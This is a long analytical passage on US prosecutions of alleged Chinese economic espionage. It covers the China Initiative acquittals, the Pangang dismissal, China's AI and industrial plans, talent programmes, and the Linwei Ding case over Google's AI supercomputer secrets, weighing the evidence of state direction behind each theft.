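The jury could not agree in June 2021, and the government announced that it would retry Hu. On 9 September Judge Varlan acquitted him on every count. A judge can do this only if no rational jury could convict, even after drawing all reasonable inferences in the prosecution's favour. That is harder for a defendant to achieve than persuading a jury to doubt. Varlan found no evidence that Hu meant to deceive NASA about the bargain, and NASA had received the research it paid for.

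Hu's lawyer, Phil Lomonaco, went further, telling Times Higher Education that the FBI had gone looking for Chinese economic espionage and "concocted a crime where one did not exist" (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, 2021). The court did not accuse anyone of inventing a crime, but its account shows how a failed espionage inquiry could end up in the public count of China cases under another charge.

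Agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement, all over ties with China that he had allegedly left out of grant applications. More than 170 MIT professors signed a letter supporting him, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). New information later led the Department of Justice to concede that it could "no longer meet its burden of proof", and the court dismissed the case before trial on 20 January 2022. The next day prosecutors agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, an engineer at the University of Arkansas, who agreed to plead guilty to one false statement to the FBI. Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases*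 (2022) treats the two outcomes as possible signs of a new approach.

The department retired the Initiative's name in February 2022. *The China Initiative is dead, but its repercussions live on* (The China Project, 2022) reports that Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, said it had "fueled a narrative of intolerance and bias" and could have a chilling effect on scientists. The Initiative's work became part of a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

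One of the failed prosecutions concerned alleged theft rather than paperwork. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney, sitting without a jury, acquitted the chip maker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and other charges. She found that prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated data from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). Sessions had announced the indictment on the day he launched the Initiative, and the Commerce Department had blacklisted the company more than five years before the verdict. Micron's secrets had been taken, and Fujian Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, had pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020. But prosecutors have little experience of proving a Chinese company's part in such thefts, since American courts have convicted many individuals but rarely tried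 Chinese firms, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets*.

### The Pangang dismissal

In July 2026 the Justice Department gave up its case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker. The case was much closer to the services' argument because it concerned theft and the defendant belonged to the Chinese state. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls it the first case to charge a company owned by the Chinese government under the Economic Espionage Act.

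Prosecutors alleged every step from state interest to state direction. They said that in the early 1990s Chinese officials made it a priority to produce titanium dioxide, a white pigment, by an efficient process that Chinese companies had failed to develop. The officials enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited employees of the chemical company DuPont to steal its method. Between 1998 and 2011 Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, which used his information to design production lines.

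Liew was convicted under the Act in 2014 and sentenced to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had added Pangang to the case in 2012. Pangang spent years arguing that they had not served the summons properly and that it was immune as part of a foreign state. Its trial opened on 7 July 2026. On 13 July the government asked, without giving a reason, to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which means it can never bring them again. The judge agreed the same day.

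Quinn Emanuel (2026), the firm that defended Pangang, attributes the dismissal to its cross-examination of the government's witnesses. The government had also handed over FBI interview notes late, after saying that they did not exist. In Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal of Economic Espionage* (2026), the lawyer David Ryan called this "a pretty significant unforced error", but warned against assuming that it caused the dismissal, because formal FBI reports generally contain the substance of such notes. The former prosecutor Manuel Medrano called the episode "unprecedented and anomalous" in Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026).

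Prosecutors sometimes drop cases for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In February 2026 a judge in Detroit dismissed charges against three Chinese scientists accused over biological samples shipped to the University of Michigan. Their lawyers said China had helped bring this about, according to CBS News' *China helps get case dismissed against 3 scientists charged in Michigan smuggling*, which adds that the samples were mostly tiny, harmless worms. FDD (2026), a think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing, worried that a negotiated ending would set a dangerous precedent for academic espionage cases. Nothing public suggests that diplomacy ended the Pangang trial, but an unexplained dismissal is poor evidence that the accusation was false.

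The accusation against the state-owned company remains unproved and can no longer be proved in an American criminal court. The sceptics can fairly say that the government pursued the company for 14 years and never obtained a verdict, but Liew's conviction had already established that the theft took place.

The litigation also bears on Lewis's complaint about the word "China". Under the Economic Espionage Act, a foreign instrumentality is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The law on sovereign immunity is narrower and requires direct majority ownership by the state, which the Pangang companies lacked. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected their remaining claim to immunity, holding that state ownership and control do not by themselves make a company an arm of its government. A Chinese state-owned company can therefore be an instrument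 of Beijing under one American law but not under another. Writers who attribute such a company's actions to "China" have to decide which meaning they intend.

### China's own researchers and Beijing's denials

In the Pangang case, prosecutors could point out that Chinese companies had failed to develop the process themselves. That argument is harder to make about AI. MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China's economy, found that nearly half of the leading researchers it identified from a top AI conference in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, though many of them worked elsewhere. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the people who wrote the papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had never left China to study or work.

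China has many capable AI researchers, so a Chinese laboratory may well discover for itself a method that an American one is keeping secret. Researchers everywhere read the same published papers and face the same engineering problems. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence of theft, and anyone who treats each new one as a sign of espionage will often be wrong.

Chinese laboratories' ability does not remove the motive to steal, however. A good laboratory can make better use of a stolen training technique than a poor one, and a laboratory that is a few months behind may gain more from a shortcut than one that is years behind. The strength of Chinese research counts against inferring theft from progress, but it has little bearing on whether anyone has tried to steal.

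The Chinese government relies on the same point when it credits the country's progress to its own people. Its other denials are mostly general, including its rejections of the June 2026 warning about job platforms and of MI5's September alert on the China General Technology Research Institute. Spokespeople often add that China opposes hacking and is a victim of it.

Any government would deny spying whether or not it was guilty, so a flat denial is very weak evidence of innocence. Beijing cannot easily give a detailed answer to a speech that contains no details. But when MI5 named an institute, Beijing could have published who owns it and who pays for its projects. Chinese state media have sometimes offered better evidence. After Hu's acquittal, China Daily quoted the American judge's finding that the US government had not proved an intent to defraud NASA, which readers could check.

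### What the failed prosecutions leave open

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that a professor's grant forms have little to do with hacking or the theft of designs. Varlan was deciding whether Hu had defrauded NASA, and neither verdict would have shown whether China steals technology. Prosecutors can also try only the people they can arrest. They can arrest a professor on an American campus, but a hacker working for the MSS in China is very unlikely to enter an American courtroom, so the China Initiative's record mostly reflects the suspects who were easiest to reach.

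A criminal court also demands far more certainty than an intelligence analyst does. A claim with a 75 per cent chance of being true counts as "likely" on the British scale, but a jury only that sure of guilt should acquit. The suspicion of espionage against Hu was weaker still, because investigators had abandoned it before they charged him.

Some prosecutors did prove a connection to the state. Xu Yanjun, convicted over aviation secrets, was an intelligence officer. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, faced charges in 2008 of economic espionage and acting as a foreign agent. According to CSIS, prosecutors determined that he had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979, and a judge convicted him in 2009. Private gain therefore cannot explain every case. These cases also meet Lewis's standard, because the evidence concerned particular people and what they did for particular officials.

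The court record does give reason not to treat an arrest, an indictment or a number of open investigations as proof. Officials presented the prosecutions of Hu, Chen and Fujian Jinhua as part of a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and none of the three ended in a conviction. An accusation about AI that rests only on an indictment deserves the same caution, especially about whether the state was involved.

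## Do China's plans and talent programmes show an intent to steal?

McCallum was talking about China's ambition when he told his London audience that public plans such as Made in China 2025 "show the intent plainly". In the text MI5 released, he had just said that the scale of this ambition was "not really a secret", which Beijing would probably not dispute. But he soon listed methods, starting with covert theft, and a listener could easily have concluded that the plans show an intent to steal.

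McCallum also said that "clandestine espionage methodology isn't always necessary", because a company may sign away its technology. A government that wants foreign technology can buy it, hire the people who understand it, pay its own researchers to catch up, or steal it. China's plans are available in English, so anyone can check which of these methods they include.

### The wording of the plans

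The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Made in China 2025 in May 2015. It said that Chinese manufacturing was "large but not strong" and relied heavily on other countries for core technologies and high-end equipment, according to the translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Made in China 2025* (2022). The State Council wanted China to lead world manufacturing by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Its goal for 2035 was only "an intermediate level", as translated by the Congressional Research Service (2026), which works for the US Congress.

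On foreign technology, the State Council told officials to support Chinese companies in buying or investing in foreign ones and in opening research centres abroad. It wanted foreign companies and institutes to open laboratories in China, and it promised better protection for intellectual property. It also wanted China to depend much less on foreign core technologies by 2025, a target it attached to a set of Chinese engineering projects. It did not tell anyone in these passages to obtain a secret without permission.

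A year later the Party's Central Committee issued a broader innovation strategy. According to the summary in CSET's *Outline of the National Innovation-Driven Development Strategy*, the strategy identifies foreign talent and technology transfer as crucial to China's emerging industries. "Technology transfer" can mean a licence that both sides want, but Western companies also use the phrase for technology they felt they had to hand over to sell in China.

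Made in China 2025 deals mainly with manufacturing, from aircraft to tractors. The State Council released a separate plan for AI, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). In it, the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading AI researchers. It wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan.

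Much of the AI plan is a research agenda for Chinese scientists, covering problems from unsupervised learning to brain-inspired chips. The State Council also asked officials to help strong Chinese AI companies make acquisitions, invest in start-ups and set up research centres abroad. It called for "the precise introduction of peak AI talent" through special channels, with machine learning and self-driving among the priority fields. It named Thousand Talents, then the best-known talent programme, as one means of recruitment. Officials were also to encourage "flexible" recruitment through joint projects and technical advice, which would let researchers contribute without giving up jobs abroad.

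That last instruction matters more to a Western laboratory than the talk of leading the world, because a person who works for two employers may owe secrecy to both and may be tempted to hide one from the other. The other methods in the plans also have ordinary, lawful uses and unlawful ones.

| Method | Lawful form | Unlawful variant |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or investing in foreign companies | An open purchase that regulators can examine | The buyer hides whom it is acting for |
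| Research centres abroad | Hiring local engineers to do new work | Staff send home export-controlled technology or a former employer's files |
| Foreign companies' laboratories in China | Joint research under contract | Local staff copy the company's secrets |
| Full-time recruitment | The recruit brings skill and experience | The recruit brings documents, code or designs |
| Part-time advice and joint projects | The adviser's main employer knows and agrees | The adviser passes on confidential work |

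A government could publish the same plans whether or not it meant to steal. It would not print an order to break other countries' laws in either case, so the absence of such an order does little to clear Beijing. The promises about intellectual property are an equally weak defence, since a country with a growing number of patents would want to protect them anyway.

The plans list the technologies China wants, with dates and sums of money. Officials and companies under pressure to meet a target may not ask where a useful technology came from, so the plans make attempts at theft more likely. A security service can sensibly use them to decide which companies to warn. The plans show beyond reasonable dispute that the Chinese state is interested in AI, but they aren't evidence that any particular attempt at theft took place.

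### Military-civil fusion

Both plans promote military-civil fusion, the policy of moving technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. In the AI plan, the State Council called for regular coordination among universities, companies and the military industry, and for shared use of research platforms. It wanted civilian AI applied quickly to national defence, including command and decision-making.

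The policy concerns what happens to a technology once it is inside China. An American company that sells an image-recognition system to a civilian partner in Hangzhou should expect that the army may use it, even if the partner dealt honestly. That risk is a good argument for export controls, but it is not evidence that the partner stole anything.

Military-civil fusion does give China a motive to steal. Western export rules prevent the People's Liberation Army from openly buying much of the technology it wants, so it has to develop that technology itself, obtain it through a civilian company that conceals the real customer, or steal it. Both plans also predate October 2022, when the United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The plans emphasise buying and investing, but those options have since narrowed, so the plans are a poor guide to how Chinese officials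 would try to get the same things today.

### What the National Intelligence Law can compel

McCallum and Vigneault both said that Chinese law can force people to help the state. People who say this are usually referring to the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7, as quoted in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work "according to law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help.

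Readers disagree widely about what these two articles mean. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes Article 7 as an announcement that the Party would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. Rush Doshi (2024), a former White House official, made a more limited claim to a Senate committee, that the Party can compel Chinese entities and individuals to cooperate with the intelligence services and to keep that cooperation secret.

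Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and the Chinese government reject even Doshi's reading. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, which said that Chinese law could not oblige Huawei to plant spying tools in its equipment. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that China did not and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries. Supporters of this view stress the words "according to law" and Article 8, which tells intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little when a company cannot enforce them in an independent court.

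Clarke's argument is stronger, but it also makes Article 7 less important. If a security agency can get what it wants regardless of the law, it could also do so before 2017. According to prosecutors, Chung, the Boeing engineer, was taking Chinese orders decades earlier. The state did not need Article 7 to run agents, and the article's existence doesn't show that it runs any inside AI companies.

The legal duty to "support, assist, and cooperate" easily covers a company handing over something it already has, such as a start-up giving an MSS officer a copy of a model on its servers. Reading the same words as an order to go and get something, such as by breaking into a competitor, is a stretch, though an agency that nobody can refuse may read them that broadly. The more defensible reading is that the state can demand whatever a Chinese company holds, however the company obtained it. The law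 doesn't show whether the state has ever asked for stolen AI.

Article 7 is narrower than some officials have suggested. It covers citizens and organisations, whereas Vigneault claimed at Stanford that it reaches everyone of Chinese origin. The Chinese authorities might still pressure a foreigner's relatives in China, but they would be relying on threats rather than on the article.

Information can also leave a laboratory without anyone ordering it. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), by a group of scientists who advise the US government, points out that a Chinese student may take the duty to cooperate for granted and may not know that American research groups do not routinely tell officials about their work. To an employer, the leak would look the same whether it came from a misunderstanding or an intelligence officer's request.

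### How a talent programme works

The plans reach individual researchers mainly through the talent programmes. The Communist Party's Organization Department, which manages the Party's personnel, started Thousand Talents in 2008 to bring back scientists and entrepreneurs who had left China. It later added tracks for younger researchers and for foreigners. A typical recruitment had five steps.

1. A Chinese university, institute or company found a candidate, or the candidate approached it.
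2. The two agreed on a post, and the employer submitted an application with the candidate's record and proposed research. An entrepreneur submitted a business plan and described the technology behind it.
3. Specialists reviewed the application, and officials made the final choice.
4. The recruit signed a contract with the employer that covered pay, time to be spent in China and sometimes the ownership of results.
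5. The central government paid a bonus, and the province, city or employer could add housing and research money.

Full-time recruits received a bonus of one million yuan, then roughly $150,000. Part-time recruits kept their foreign jobs and usually had to spend at least two months a year in China. Famous scientists could negotiate much more. According to American prosecutors, Wuhan University of Technology offered the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of lying about his part in the programme and of tax offences, but prosecutors never accused him of stealing anything.

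JASON found "nothing intrinsically wrong" with recruiting in this way, and noted that American institutions also attract foreign scientists with named chairs, start-up funds and help with housing. Security services have more reason to worry about the business plans that entrepreneurs submit. An applicant has to persuade the reviewers that he can build something valuable in China, and the easiest way may be to describe what his current employer has built. Officials could discourage this by asking for proof that he owns the technology. If they ask only how advanced it is, they reward theft, even if none of them intends to.

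In 2018, as American investigators took more interest in Thousand Talents, Chinese institutions largely stopped mentioning it in public. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, a programme under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had replaced it. Qiming recruited in fields including semiconductors and offered signing bonuses of three to five million yuan and help buying a home. The ministry does not publish the names of the people it selects.

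The secrecy has an innocent explanation. American prosecutors had been charging academics over undeclared Chinese posts, so a recruit might well want to stay off any list. But the secrecy also means a foreign company can't look up whether a departing engineer has been recruited, so it may not know to check what the engineer downloaded.

Chinese cities also run their own talent schemes. Shenzhen's Peacock Plan has paid individual recruits between 1.6 million and 3 million yuan, and the former Google engineer Linwei Ding applied to a talent plan in Shanghai. Cities compete for the same people because officials want employers and tax revenue, so these payments are better evidence of local economic policy than of what the MSS wants.

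### The Senate subcommittee and JASON

In November 2019 the staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the talent programmes, based partly on recruits' contracts. They counted more than 200 programmes and wrote that Thousand Talents had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Some contracts forbade recruits to disclose them, and some required Chinese permission to end them. The staff argued that such terms gave researchers a reason to lie on American grant applications and to set up "shadow labs" in China that duplicated their American work. One member of Thousand Talents downloaded more than 30,000 files from a US national laboratory without authorisation shortly before leaving for China.

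The contracts are the most valuable part of this evidence because Chinese institutions offered them to recruits. A university that only wants a good scientist has little reason to forbid him from telling his current employer. Still, a secrecy clause requires concealment, and people conceal second jobs for many reasons besides theft. The 30,000 files are evidence of an attempt by one recruit, who might have taken them to impress his new employer, to continue his own research or because someone asked him to.

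JASON published its report a month later. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, had asked how to protect that research without closing it off. JASON's scientists heard from the intelligence services and law enforcement and saw classified evidence, so they were better placed to judge the problem than most outside critics. They sorted improper foreign influence into reward, deception, coercion and theft. They found that all four occurred, with "enough verified instances to warrant concern and action", but could not establish how often.

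The report describes deception as the most widespread of the four, and one of its examples involves AI. Several JASON members had heard at their own institutions that foreign student networks advised applicants for American visas not to mention subjects such as hypersonics, acoustics and AI, to improve their chances. The members called this evidence anecdotal. It shows that students expected AI to attract suspicion, but a student who only wanted a visa would have had the same reason to follow the advice as one sent to collect information.

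Secrecy clauses can expose researchers to coercion, according to JASON. A researcher signs a contract that forbids disclosure, then leaves it off a form where his American university asks about outside work. Whoever holds the contract can now threaten to expose him. A recruiter can use that threat to demand unpublished results later, so the contract need not mention them. In his London speech, McCallum read out MI5 security advice from 1990 that described a similar technique, in which Chinese officers slowly befriend a target to create "a debt of obligation". JASON had seen examples of coercive contracts and heard accounts of coercion from the intelligence services, but did not know how common coercion was.

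The JASON scientists thought some cases that the services had classed as theft by foreign researchers looked like ordinary academic sharing, for instance between a professor and a former assistant who was starting a research group in another country. A similar mistake would be easy to make in AI, where researchers often exchange code and early results. But under JASON's definition, a researcher commits theft if he takes materials from one laboratory to another that he runs abroad, against the rules of either institution. This applies even if he made the materials himself, because his employer owns them.

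The two inquiries recommended different remedies. According to FAS, an American science-policy organisation, the Senate staff wanted the government to consider limited new restrictions on the basic research it funds. JASON rejected such restrictions as impractical and counterproductive, and preferred to make researchers declare all their commitments and to treat failures to do so as misconduct. Slides from a later session of COGR, an association of American research institutions, describe the 2019 findings as "still entirely relevant".

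JASON's remedy would also produce better evidence. If every recruit had to declare a Chinese post, hiding one would be more suspicious than it was when the rules were vague and many people ignored them. Employers could use the declarations to decide what each researcher could safely work on.

### Who accepted the offers

Investigators study the recruits who got into trouble, but researchers who study the programmes as employment policy have looked at a much larger group. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang examined Young Thousand Talents, the track for early-career researchers. They found that its recruits were very able but generally not from the very top of their field before they returned to China. After returning, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, which Shi and his colleagues attributed mainly to larger research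 teams and better access to funding.

This supports the innocent explanation for the programme as a whole, because money and assistants are the usual ways to make a scientist more productive, but it does not rule out theft by individuals. Few people would publish a stolen trade secret in a journal, so a study of publications would miss it. The article also covers academic science in general, whereas much of the most valuable AI knowledge is now inside companies that publish little.

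Zegart and Johnston found that DeepSeek relied mostly on researchers who had never left China, which suggests that foreign recruitment only partly explains China's progress in AI. The talent programmes may still matter a great deal for the minority who have worked abroad. An engineer who has trained a very large model can save a new team months of failed experiments by working from memory, without taking any files. Most of what such an engineer knows is general skill that he is free to use anywhere, but courts often have trouble separating it from a former employer's secrets.

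MI5's alert on the China General Technology Research Institute, the most specific allegation of 2026 about the Chinese state and AI researchers, concerned research funding rather than a talent programme. If the alert is correct, an intelligence service has used ordinary research funding as cover and could presumably use a talent programme in the same way. It is therefore reasonable to look closely at who is behind an offer, though most offers could still be genuine.

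### What a request for theft would look like

An outsider would need evidence from before a theft to show that a talent programme had solicited it. A written request for a company's code or designs would be good evidence, and a contract that made payment depend on delivering technology the recruit had no right to transfer would be nearly as good. Without such documents, investigators might show that reviewers knew an applicant's technology belonged to his employer and approved the award anyway. That would count as state direction even if the theft was the applicant's own idea.

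The case of Xiaorong You comes closer to this standard than most. She was a chemist at Coca-Cola in Atlanta and then at Eastman Chemical in Tennessee. She took trade secrets about the coatings that line drink cans and planned to produce the coatings in China with the Weihai Jinhong Group. The Justice Department said she and the company received millions of dollars in Chinese government grants for the venture, including a Thousand Talents award. In 2021 a jury convicted her of economic espionage as well as theft of trade secrets.

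The programme in that case put public money behind a business built on stolen formulas, which goes well beyond a general interest in coatings. The jury also found that You intended or knew that her theft would benefit the Chinese state. It did not have to decide whether anyone in a talent office had asked her to take the formulas, or whether the reviewers knew whose they were. A programme that pays for promising technology without checking its origin could have produced the same result.

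Her case also concerned coatings, a field where a written formula can be worth a great deal to a factory. In the closest AI case, Ding's, the judge threw out the economic espionage convictions.

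## When an engineer takes AI secrets to a Chinese company, is the state behind it?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied designs for the company's AI supercomputers while secretly involved with start-ups in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of trade secret theft and economic espionage, the first espionage conviction over AI. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that, when he made the copies, Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

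### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. He was allowed to read confidential documents about them but not to keep personal copies. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he took copies from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

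Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered Google's Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs for itself, and the machines and software built around them. Two covered its systems for graphics processors, AI chips it buys from another company. The last two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Reuters reported that some of the blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

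None of the categories included model weights, so a company that received the files could not have run Google's models. It would have had a detailed guide to building the kind of machine that trains them, but it would still have needed a factory to make the chips.

Published figures for how much he took range from 105 documents to 14,000 pages, mostly because some count all the confidential material he moved and others only what the jury had to judge. Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in the later indictment, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). At trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. Only 105 of those documents allegedly contained trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing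 AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* are most likely those 105 documents, at about 20 pages each.

### Two start-ups and their hoped-for customers

In June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company planning to make software to speed up AI work on graphics processors. The emails indicated that Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors to raise money for Rongshu, and he never told Google.

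By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups and trains their founders. In November he gave a MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of Zhisuan for capital, and pitched to investors at the programme's conference in Beijing. A few days later he shared a document about Google's computing platform in Zhisuan's chat group, containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

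Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar conduct, but "not quite as blatantly". He said Ding had gone on "a marketing spree". Ding's openness with investors fits a founder trying to raise money much better than an agent working for an intelligence officer, who would have had good reason not to advertise where his technology came from.

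The evidence that Ding had the Chinese state in mind dates from the last months of 2023. His slides for investors cited the State Council's 2017 AI plan and government rules on generative AI. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. An internal memo dated 14 December listed government agencies and universities among the customers Zhisuan hoped to win. The Justice Department also said the trial evidence showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips. Its announcement of the verdict did not name the entities.

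Quoting a government plan to investors is weak evidence of wanting to help that government, because founders everywhere tell investors that official policy favours their market. The memo and the two entities are stronger evidence because they concern particular customers that Zhisuan would have supplied.

### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. After Google noticed, he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving the company. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the files in the first account.

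Within weeks he downloaded those files to his own computer. The Justice Department says he did so less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so the download came after the signed statement. He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024.

Google learned on 29 December that Ding had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Its security cameras showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January.

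The false statement and the borrowed badge are strong evidence of theft, but they do little to establish whether the state was involved. A man hiding a second job and stolen files from his employer would behave in much the same way whether his customer was a government ministry or a private investor.

### The difference between theft and espionage

Prosecutors did not at first accuse Ding of helping the Chinese state. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) contained four counts of theft of trade secrets and none of economic espionage. Eleven months later, prosecutors replaced it with a 14-count indictment that charged him with both offences for each of seven categories of secrets. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and appear in the federal criminal code as sections 1832 (theft of trade secrets) and 1831 (economic espionage).

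| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
| The thief's state of mind about the benefit | Intended it | Intended it or knew it would follow |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not part of the offence |
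| Request from a government | Not needed | Not needed |
| Maximum for each count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Before trial, Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts. They argued that espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, and that Ding had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria rejected both arguments on 11 June 2025. He wrote that although the statute's title includes the word "espionage", its text requires neither dealings with a government nor disclosure of the secrets. It requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

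Even if Ding's espionage convictions had survived, therefore, they would not have shown state direction.

Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* reports that Chhabria already doubted part of the prosecution's case. He accepted that a plan to provide services directly to government bodies could satisfy the law. He was less convinced by the claims that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance its national goals. He found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, rather than to benefit himself from an opportunity the government was providing. Prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the government, not just to China as a country.

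Without that limit, the two offences would largely merge whenever the buyer was Chinese. The Chinese government wants the country's AI industry to grow, so any theft that helps a Chinese AI company indirectly helps the government. An engineer who took the same files to a private company in Shenzhen, without any thought of the government, would be guilty of economic espionage because the theft supported China's industrial policy.

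### The trial

Chhabria also limited the evidence prosecutors could use to show Ding's state of mind. His *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*, issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, excluded Ding's statements to the police officers and FBI agents who came to search his home, because they had violated the rule on warning suspects of their rights. It allowed the evidence from Ding's devices. The prosecutors therefore had to establish what Ding was thinking mostly from what he had written and done.

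The defence told the jury that the documents were not legally trade secrets, which an owner must take reasonable steps to protect. On the espionage counts, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said in closing that for months his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, Fondo argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the secrets.

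That last point could not defeat either charge, since neither law requires a handover, but it matters for judging what China obtained. The public evidence shows that Ding held the files in his own accounts and on his own computer, but not that Zhisuan, Rongshu or a government body ever received them. Ding may have used what he remembered in his work for the start-ups, but that would be harder to trace.

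On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) used nearly the same words.

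The jury had not found that Ding acted "on behalf of" the Chinese government. That phrase suggests that the government had asked him to, or at least that he was acting as its representative. Chhabria had ruled seven months earlier that prosecutors did not have to prove any contact with a government. The jurors only had to decide that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit.

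### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Ding's lawyers filed for acquittal in February. Chhabria held hearings in May and June and focused on dates at both. A thief must have the required intent when he commits the theft, and the prosecutors had charged a theft that ended on 17 April 2023.

| Date | What Ding did with Google's files | His dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Starts uploading | |
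| June 2022 | Continues | Receives the Rongshu job emails |
| December 2022 to April 2023 | Continues; the charged period ends on 17 April | Helps Rongshu raise money |
| 30 May 2023 | The uploads to his first account have stopped | Applies to MiraclePlus for Zhisuan |
| September and October 2023 | | Earliest evidence the judge cited of a plan to work with state-controlled bodies |
| November 2023 | | Cites state AI policy to investors |
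| December 2023 | Downloads the files to his own computer | Prepares the talent application; Zhisuan memo on government customers |

The first evidence of a plan involving the state dates from about five months after the charged copying ended. Chhabria told prosecutors in June that they had "never linked" the two, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. He found it very hard to conclude from what Ding did in September or October that Ding had the intention in April.

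The timing of the December download helps the prosecutors, since by then Ding was plainly thinking about government customers. But Judge Chhabria doubted that the download was a theft, because Ding had already stolen the files and was only moving them to another device. He also said that the prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as a theft. Fondo said the prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

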